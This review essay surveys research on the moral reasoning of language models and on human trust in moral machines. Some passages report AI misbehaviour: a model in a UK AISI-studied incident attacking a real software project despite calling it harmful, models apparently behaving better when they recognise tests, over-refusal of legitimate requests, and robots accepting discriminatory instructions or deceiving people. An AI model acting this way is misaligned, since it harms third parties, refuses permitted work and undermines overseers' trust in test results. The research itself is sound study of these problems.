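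The reply shows that a score of 70% is weak evidence of poor moral reasoning, but it is less successful in showing that models reason well. Four much smaller models wrote rubrics that captured 81.2% to 86.2% of the human considerations, though their ordinary analyses scored only 53.5% to 58.4%. If a model with only three billion parameters does nearly as well as the best ones, the task may take little more than listing what usually matters in a dilemma. More general criteria are also easier to meet, and language models proposed and reviewed the rewriting.

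In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They classified 2,559 of the model-only considerations as "practical wisdom or framing", but many of these were general advice, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers more often added particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career or to an institution. Practical wisdom depends on noticing such details, so the models' higher count in this category doesn't show that they have more practical wisdom.

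The difference between the two tasks also matters to users. The care-home resident won't ask her robot for a marking scheme. She would get something closer to an ordinary analysis, and she needs it to mention her headache unprompted. But Zhu and Lazar are right that good reasoning is selective, and an adviser who mentioned every possible consideration would be little help to someone who had just fallen.

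### Same case, different wording

Competent advice should not depend on how someone phrases the question. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. A second study, with 474 people, found that most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this tendency. A third study found both biases again with everyday problems.

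*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a final study that compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1, to find the source of the biases. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training did not. Maier concluded that the biases came from training models to behave as companies and users think a good chatbot should. If so, the training that makes a chatbot's advice sound considerate can also bias it.

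In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with pairs of questions. In a care-home version, someone might ask a model whether a robot should call a doctor, then whether the robot should cancel a call it is about to make. If the model answers "no" both times, its answers conflict on whether the doctor should come, but both favor the robot doing nothing.

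Across 218 such pairs, the share in which a model answered "no" to both questions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Within each family of models, the larger version showed less of this bias. The rate was 49% for the small version of Llama 3.1, for example, and 11% for the large one. But Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in another 23% of pairs, so it contradicted itself more often than the large Llama model did. The average rate of double noes was about 30% on scenarios that the researchers chose because simulated philosophers disagreed on them, and about 17% on a random selection from the whole pool.

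None of these eight models was among the leading ones in 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models still favour inaction. Two other studies from late 2026 did find that more recent models are still sensitive to how a question is presented.

### Can models rank moral values?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) start from the minimal requirement that a model that weighs values against one another should be able to rank wrongs by severity. If it judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, a property called transitivity. If it instead judges C worse than A, its choices form a cycle that no ranking could produce.

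The researchers gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including care, fairness and loyalty. Because models choose with some randomness, the researchers used the probability of each choice. They tested 60 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation for each model. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair in only 8 sets. The looser assumption that a model draws on several rankings at random fitted only 13 sets.

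Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's model ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

Averaging can hide this instability, as an example with invented figures shows. The percentages are how often a model gives each judgment.

| Judgment | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
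| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| C is worse than A | 60% | 10% | 35% |

In set 1, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Its judgments in set 2 form a circle in the opposite direction. Yet in the averages, A ranks worst, then B, then C. Wasson and colleagues found the same effect in their data. After averaging, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same moral ranking, which also resembled that of most people, but this ranking matched none of the individual sets.

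The study probably understates what models can do, because it used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, with reasoning switched off. A model that works through a problem first might be more consistent. The best performer, GPT-5.2, fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. Order affects people's moral choices too. But passing the test would prove little, as the researchers accept, because a model that ranked wrongs alphabetically would also be perfectly transitive.

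Lazar's group tried a related test that doesn't depend on comparing different values. It took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, in which some desirable feature steadily increased. As the feature increases, a coherent model should more strongly prefer the statement to a fixed alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, whereas a model without chatbot training scored 10%. Training had made models much more coherent, but not fully coherent.

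### From answers to actions

Lazar distinguishes knowing which actions the reasons support from being disposed to take them. The tests described so far mostly measure the knowledge, and even there, the general principles a model endorses may not carry over to its judgments of particular cases. According to MINT Lab, one study found that the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in a questionnaire explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

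Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant where a leak is developing, and must either intervene or wait for legal review. In another, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it either answers a customer's question about data privacy or just sends a link. The researchers tested whether a model's decisions met four conditions, without prescribing right answers.

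| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the situation does not change the decision |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, decisions stay the same or shift in one direction |
| Decisiveness | The model decides the same way nearly every time |
| Pareto viability | If everyone concerned wants one option and the rules allow it, the model chooses it |

Each condition gets a score, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any condition makes the total zero. The decisiveness score, for example, is the average of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) over the levels of the stakes, where *p* is the probability that the model takes an action. A model that recommends the costlier plan 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that does so half the time scores zero.

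No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Rewording alone could change Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking an action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. A good score in one job did not predict a good score in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

Raising the stakes had a more sensible effect, with decisions usually staying the same or moving steadily in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the costlier plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in only 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. The researchers conclude that alignment may not yet meaningfully apply to such systems. That seems too strong given this result and a study of only three scripted yes-or-no decisions.

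High scores don't show that a model has practical wisdom either. Several models did very well on the chemical leak by deferring to an engineer regardless of the stakes. In the privacy case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept applying a good principle, openness, when it no longer applied. It insisted on giving out details even after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

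Lazar's group also ran another test of whether models can tell when a rule doesn't apply. The researchers asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and mixed in requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart, though every model was too inclined to favor following the rules. A care robot with this tendency might stick to its rule and leave Scheutz's patient in pain.

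A model can also act against its own stated judgment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

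This case shows that a correct answer to a moral question can be poor evidence of what a model will do. It involves one model in an unusual situation, with some of its safeguards off, so it doesn't show how often a model's answers and actions differ in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included remarks that the situation was a test. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising tests, and might not carry over to real work.

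### Robots that run on language models

A robot has to find the moral problem in what it sees and hears. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 benchmark called EgoNormia, which uses first-person video to test whether models understand physical and social norms. Even the best models did far worse than people. Lazar objects that many of its multiple-choice questions have no clear right answer. His group has labelled 190 video clips and instead asks models for a full moral analysis of each. He makes no definitive claim about how well the models do, because there is no human comparison.

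In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) gave language models written tasks like those a robot might face. Some models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids, and some labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" ones, as untrustworthy. In a care home, a robot that took away a resident's walking frame could cause a serious fall. The study tested models that are now old, and no robot carried out the instructions, so it shows a danger in using those models to control robots but doesn't measure how often a current robot would do harm.

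Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is closer to the problem of the girl and the toaster. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to create situations in which a robot might do something undesirable, and measured how well models' judgments matched people's. The best result, 84.3%, came from giving a model a "constitution" of rules that the researchers had generated automatically.

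A childminding robot that did this well would recognise many household dangers. But a score of 84.3% still means about 157 mismatches in every 1,000 test questions. The benchmark's questions also direct the model's attention to a possible danger, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to notice a danger, such as scissors in a toaster, without being asked about it.

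## Ratings studies: how people judge machines that seem moral

Users rarely see a model's test scores. They judge a machine by how it looks, what it writes or says, and what they have heard about it. Psychologists mostly study these judgments by asking people for ratings, and the results seem to conflict. People often prefer a chatbot's moral arguments to a person's, yet they report less moral trust in a robot than in a person who gives the same advice.

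### How much moral agency people ascribe to machines

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of about half of the entities and answered questions about them on a scale from 0 to 100.

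Two questions measured mental agency: how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can control itself. Another two measured moral agency: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome.

The AI systems' average scores for mental agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, Tombot's robot dog, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. For moral agency, they ranged from 23 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. The car scored about as high as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about as high as a cat. An adult human scored 94 on both measures.

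People therefore seem to hold machines more responsible than their ratings of the machines' minds would suggest. Those ratings explained just 11% of the variation in the AI systems' moral agency scores. Participants considered Cicero the best planner of the 14, but it scored above only the Roomba and a chess program for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the Tesla scored highly because it can do serious physical harm. However, the gap between the ratings of mind and moral agency is hard to interpret because the two measures use different questions. Even a dinner plate scored 9 for moral agency. Nobody asked participants whether a machine can tell right from wrong, so the study is better evidence that people are ready to blame a Tesla than that they think it has good moral judgment.

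That readiness could benefit manufacturers. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about 100 people, in which researchers led some participants to see more of a mind in an AI system. Those participants held the AI more responsible for a harm (*d* = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation) and the company less responsible (*d* = −0.34). Both results only just passed a lenient statistical test, so they need replication. If the effect is real, a company that gives its robot a more humanlike manner may shift some blame for its failures onto the robot.

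Participants in the larger study gave much lower scores for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. No machine averaged more than 17, and ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock. A minority could believe otherwise without raising the average much, and Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which 10% of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient. Still, most people do not appear to believe that chatbots have feelings, so Turkle's worry about simulated affection seems less pressing for the average user than the worry about competence.

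### Moral Turing Tests

A computer passes the Turing Test if human judges can't distinguish its answers from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the judges read discussions about morality. A machine might fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version. Judges say whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

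In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran modified forms of both tests with 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as shooting a dog, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers the researchers had collected from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course.

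Participants first compared the passages without being told that a computer had written any of them, and only seven people guessed. They rated the writer of GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and as a better person. Ratings of compassion did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which. Depending on the pair, between 58% and 82% of participants answered correctly. Four fifths of participants were right on more than half the pairs, compared with about 38% expected from guessing.

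The preference for GPT-4 was widespread but mild. Each participant's score on a quality could range from −10, for choosing the computer every time, to +10, for choosing the human every time. Someone who chose the computer four times, chose the human three times and had no preference three times would score −1. The average was −1.2 for virtue and −3.0 for intelligence. The overall effect size (*r* = −0.64) counts as large, but it reflects how consistently people favoured the computer more than how strongly they favoured it.

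Preferring a passage and recognising its author are different tasks. Writing about an armed robbery, the student complained that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 cited the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader may think GPT-4's passage is better reasoned and, once she knows that a computer wrote one of the two, easily tell which. When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer on average.

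Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped participants identify them, but their data offer some evidence against this. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages more strongly on moral wrongs than on breaches of convention, but were slightly better at identifying them on the latter. If quality had been the main clue, they would more likely have done better on moral wrongs. The content of the passages could also have helped them. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that people and language models both tended to reject utilitarian solutions to complex dilemmas, but that the models were more sensitive to whether the dilemma had a personal framing.

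*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference itself to style. If that is right, participants mistook polished writing for virtue. But style is hard to separate from content, because a phrase such as "personal autonomy" sounds educated and also names a moral consideration that the student left out.

A survey of 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23, also suggests that people infer morality from other attractive qualities. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked them to imagine consulting a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about dilemmas involving, for example, abortion or a conflict with their religion. Respondents who found chatbots more likeable or more intelligent also considered them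 more moral, but not more autonomous. These associations were small (standardised coefficients of 0.21 and 0.20) and may partly reflect a general enthusiasm for chatbots that raised every answer. Respondents read no actual advice, so the survey can't show whether a friendlier reply would have changed their opinion.

GPT-4 may have written better paragraphs than the undergraduates, so the participants who preferred its passages weren't necessarily wrong. But the relevant facts were plain, as in Kilov and colleagues' easier cases, and explaining why it is wrong to shoot a dog is easy. The passages are therefore little evidence of how well a robot would judge falls and headaches.

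### A chatbot against a newspaper's ethicist

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a harder standard than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a companion study, people also rated a GPT model's explanations slightly above those of ordinary Americans.

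In an early version of the paper, the researchers wrote that language models had "in some respects" reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are. The published title refers only to "perceived" expertise, which is the most that ratings by the public can establish, since readers who need advice from Appiah or GPT-4o are less likely to notice subtle mistakes in it.

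Another problem is that some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used may have been in GPT-4o's training data, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Meincke and colleagues therefore chose 20 columns that appeared after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. In a pilot study, people who saw both pieces of advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 60% among members of the public, 51% among business students, and 56% among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Only 11 of these experts took part in the comparison, too few to show a real preference.

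The main experiment tested how much knowing the source matters. The researchers randomly assigned 642 people to one of three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Participants | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 219 | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 211 | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 212 | 53.7% |

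Naming the sources reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points, although the advice was identical. The increase from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question changed too. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which advice was more useful. On four dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice than others had without reading it. In those cases, Appiah had said plainly what to do, and GPT-4 had been more abstract.

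This experiment appeared in March 2026 but used a model from 2023, so it can't show how people would rate the strongest models now. *A moral Turing test* (2026), a newer study published by Google DeepMind, asked people to evaluate justifications for moral and non-moral choices. They could tell whether the source was a human or a machine more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. Their agreement ratings showed no overall preference for either source. GPT-4's advantage over undergraduates may therefore depend on the comparison and the question, and might not carry over to other machines and human writers.

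### Less moral trust in a robot

An experiment about a robot gives the clearest result in the other direction. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, gave people an illustrated story set in a coal mine. A train with failed brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead, and he asks his assistant what to do. Some participants read that the assistant was human, and others that it was a state-of-the-art robot. The assistant recommended either switching the train or leaving it alone.

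Moral trust, a combined rating of how ethical and how sincere an assistant was, averaged 4.55 for the human assistant and 3.66 for the robot on a scale from 0 to 7. This is a moderate difference, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Overall, participants trusted the human's and the robot's ability and reliability about equally, but when the advice was to switch the train, they rated the robot as more capable (5.15 against 4.66). They seem to have considered the robot competent but doubted its honesty and ethics.

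The researchers excluded the trust ratings of nearly 39% of the participants who read about the robot, because these participants rejected the idea that anyone could meaningfully blame it. People who think a robot can't be blamed would probably not trust it much morally either, so the gap among the public may be larger than the study reports.

This robot probably did worse than the chatbots mainly because of the task. Participants who read the mine story knew which assistant was a robot and saw only a recommendation, with no reasoning. The closest comparison in Meincke and colleagues' experiment is the group that saw no advice, which also strongly preferred a human. GPT-4 did well when people could read its arguments, and best when they didn't know who had written them, so people may admire a machine's moral writing and still distrust the machine.

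The date of publication probably matters less. Starr and colleagues published before ChatGPT existed, when few people had read a long moral argument by a machine, but people were still reluctant in the later studies. Aharoni and colleagues' participants, who had just preferred GPT-4's passages, rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Familiarity with chatbots has evidently not removed the reluctance, though it may have reduced it.

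It is harder to say whether a body makes a difference. In Ladak and colleagues' study, the humanoid robot Sophia and the chatbots Wysa and Replika got similar scores for moral agency, which suggests that a body alone changes little. But the participants judged responsibility rather than trustworthiness, and they saw only pictures. A proper test would have a robot and a chatbot give the same advice, with the same reasons, to people who know what is advising them. Without such a test, a care home can't assume that residents will distrust a talking robot as much as people distrusted the assistant in the mine, because the residents will hear whole sentences of considerate explanation.

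### Which deceptions people accept, and whom they blame

Participants in these studies mostly judged advice that seemed honest, but *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* examined what people think when a robot misleads someone. Each of its 498 participants read one story written to match one of Danaher's three kinds of deception.

In the external state story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but her robot assistant says he will be home soon. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the superficial state story, a robot helping to carry a couch in a shop says it will feel sore tomorrow, so a worried colleague tells it to stop and gets someone else to help her.

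| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Said nobody else deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the pretended soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. The choice of story explained 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in deceptiveness ratings. Most participants evidently judged whether a robot deceives separately from whether it acts wrongly, as many philosophers do. They often defended the lie by saying that it spared Maria pain. Approval of the lie still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

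The researchers expected more participants to be unsure about the pretended soreness, because philosophers disagree about whether such signals count as deception. But for each story, about a fifth of participants were unsure.

Participants' views about who else had deceived anyone are less reassuring for people who want manufacturers to answer for their robots. After the story about filming, most people named the owner or manager of the house. After the one about soreness, three quarters named nobody but the robot, and only 21 people mentioned its programmer or creator. Only one participant named the researchers, although participants had been told explicitly that a research group had put the robot in the shop to see how workers would react, and that the robot talked in ways meant to build strong bonds with the workers. Even among people who remarked that the robot was only following its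 programming, 62% did not accuse anyone else of deception.

But each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in other ways. One robot was trying to be kind, another invaded someone's privacy, and the third left a colleague with extra work. Readers might have approved of pretended soreness if it had encouraged an injured worker to rest, and they might have condemned the lie if Maria had asked whether she had taken her heart pills. None of the stories was about a robot that pretends to have good moral judgment, so the ratings for soreness are only a rough guide to how people would judge such a robot.

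### A robot that teases

Most of these ratings came from people who read about robots. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) had 90 people interact with a real one. Turkish ice cream vendors often hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away several times before letting the customer take it. The researchers built a robot arm that did the same with an imitation cone, using tricks such as twisting the cone out of reach or swinging it in a large arc. Without warning participants about the tricks, they gave each person one cone with tricks and one without, in random order, and had them rate both experiences.

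People enjoyed the teasing. Partial eta squared, the measure of effect size, is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that the type of handover explains, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 large. The effect size was 0.45 for pleasure and 0.42 for engagement. But the teasing also lowered all three measures of moral trust: ethics (0.15), benevolence (0.27) and transparency (0.36). Participants also felt less safe and considered the robot less reliable (0.50 for both).

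Making the routine two or four times as long did not significantly change the ratings. With about 30 people for each length, the study could have missed a modest effect, but being tricked at all seems to have mattered more than how long the trick lasted. Some of the loss of moral trust may reflect unpredictability rather than moral disapproval, since a robot that keeps moving the thing you are reaching for is hard to describe as transparent.

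Liew and colleagues found that people who like chatbots more consider them more moral. The ice cream robot shows that enjoyment and moral trust can also move in opposite directions, at least when people catch the machine misleading them. Its tricks were obvious within seconds, but a care-home resident who overestimates her robot's judgment may never realize her mistake. She could keep enjoying its company and trust it no less.

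### Reported beliefs and actual behaviour

What people say about a machine may not match how they treat it. Only about a fifth of the young Malaysians said they were confident or very confident in chatbots, yet 54% used them for personal advice. Someone can ask a chatbot about a quarrel with her mother because it is free and available at midnight, without thinking it especially wise. Similarly, the people who told Starr and colleagues that nobody can blame a robot might still have diverted the train if a robot had told them to.

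Researchers also can't tell from ratings whether trust is excessive. A moral trust score of 3.66 out of 7 can't be converted into a belief about how often the robot is right, and the mine story has no record of right answers to compare it with. Researchers could ask people directly what percentage of the time they think the robot is right. But a carer who says 60% in a survey may act as though it were 90% when she is tired and the robot sounds certain.

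Some studies come closer to measuring behaviour by giving people advice and seeing whether they change their minds, but the outcome may still be an opinion. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, participants judged whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five but did not have to act on their answer.

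## Experiments: what people do when they trust a machine

Researchers have tested whether people follow machines by staging a fire, sending a robot to student housing, and having machines advise people about killing enemies and sacrificing strangers. People often followed the machines despite having little reason to. It is less clear why, because someone can defer to a machine without thinking that it is good.

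Suppose a carer lets a robot decide whether a resident's headache needs a doctor. She may trust its ability to recognise illness, or she may trust it morally. She may also trust it in neither way and be relieved, at the end of a long shift, that she doesn't have to make a hard decision herself.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If ability counts, people who consider a machine more competent should follow it more often. If morality counts, they should follow it less when it seems dishonest or callous, even if it is just as able. If people mainly want the convenience of an answer, it should hardly matter who gives it or whether it comes with reasons.

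### A robot in a fire

At Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and his colleagues asked volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one. While each volunteer sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

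*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes before. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that 42 people took part, counting smaller follow-up trials. Some of them followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

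The result is striking but comes from few people. Even if one person in five would abandon a robot that had just got lost, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 13 people did so. The participants may also have followed the robot for reasons unrelated to trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: people may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the smoke and time pressure may have mattered too.

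The robot's sign, lights and pointing arms suggested at most that it could show people the way out, not that it had good morals. Robinette wondered afterwards whether people would leave their babies with a robot labelled "child-care robot". We can't tell from his experiment, because looking after a baby takes more judgment than guiding people to an exit, and parents have longer to think than people in a smoky hallway.

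### A robot at the door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether people would trust a robot when there was no emergency. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard student residences, where signs told residents not to let strangers in behind them. A hidden operator had the robot ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. In others, it waited inside and asked to be let out.

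| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To come in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To come in with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| To go out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

The cookies made the most difference to people who were alone. Many who met the robot without cookies said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who saw the cookies thought it was delivering them. Having an obvious purpose seems to have made the robot look legitimate, although anyone could give a robot cookies to carry.

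The researchers expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, because only letting it in is a security risk. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that people were equally likely to do either. But the experiment had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those (87%) they helped it anyway, compared with 51% of the other trials. That difference was also not statistically significant, and some people mentioned bombs only in an interview afterwards, so the danger may not have occurred to them at the door. Booth and colleagues suggest that people who did think of it may have assumed that someone else would deal with it.

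The researchers count every successful entry as overtrust, which is too simple. One student let the robot in only so that she could share a video of it. The study also didn't test a human stranger, who might have got in more often than the robot. The researchers cite an American government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may therefore have held the door open more out of politeness than out of trust in the robot.

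### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, designed a task with right answers, so they could measure how much accuracy people lost by deferring to a robot. Participants imagined directing an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

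The robot's opinion was random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right. In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. They changed their identification in 58% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults did the task online and changed their identification in 67% of the rounds when the robot disagreed.

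The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. Since it disagreed in half the rounds, listening to it led to roughly 90 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions. In the simple trust model, *h* was 0.72 and *m* was 0.50, so deferring to the robot did harm.

Participants had almost no chance of discovering that the robot was useless, although the researchers thought they might have noticed that it was unreliable. Nobody told them which answers had been correct. The robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds, and two independent observers who were each right 72% of the time would disagree in about five. Many participants were also unsure of themselves, and those who changed their answers had been less confident in them than those who kept theirs. The robot had been introduced as fallible but able to process such images, so deferring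 to it was a mistake but not foolish.

The robot's perceived ability explains these results fairly well. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, and participants in the second experiment rated its skill at the task above their own. Lives were at stake in the story, but the robot only advised people on which symbol had been on a picture, so they could follow its advice without having any opinion about the robot's ethics.

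The experiments also bear on whether findings about chatbots apply to robots. Being in the room gave the robot no detectable extra influence over the students. Online, participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid, 69% with a talking machine that had no human shape, and 65% with the same machine when it gave its opinions in a text box. A face and body made little difference in this task, though they might matter more if the robot had to comfort someone or judge a person's intentions.

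### A robot that asks the wrong question

A robot can affect people's moral judgment without giving any advice. In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) studied one way this could happen. Many dialogue systems ask for clarification of an unclear command before checking whether the command is acceptable.

Jackson and Williams found in an experiment that when a robot asked a clarifying question about a command to do something wrong, the question gave people the wrong idea of what the robot would do and weakened their sense that the act was forbidden in that situation. Suppose a boy tells a household robot to break his sister's vase, and she has two. The robot asks, "Do you mean the blue one or the green one?" The robot might be programmed to refuse as soon as he answers. But a person who asked that question would seem willing to break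 a vase, so the boy could reasonably conclude that breaking one is not so bad.

The experiment is closer to the question of apparent morality than the fire or the drone task, because it varied how the robot responded to a wrong. But it measured people's judgments, so it doesn't show that anyone would go on to break a vase. It also doesn't show that the effect would last until the next day. The flaw is easier to correct than poor judgment, because engineers can have the program check a command before it asks for details.

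### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that they then showed these answers to Americans and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger into its path.

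In both versions, the advice changed people's judgments whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT's advice was in favor of it, compared with 25% when the advice was against it.

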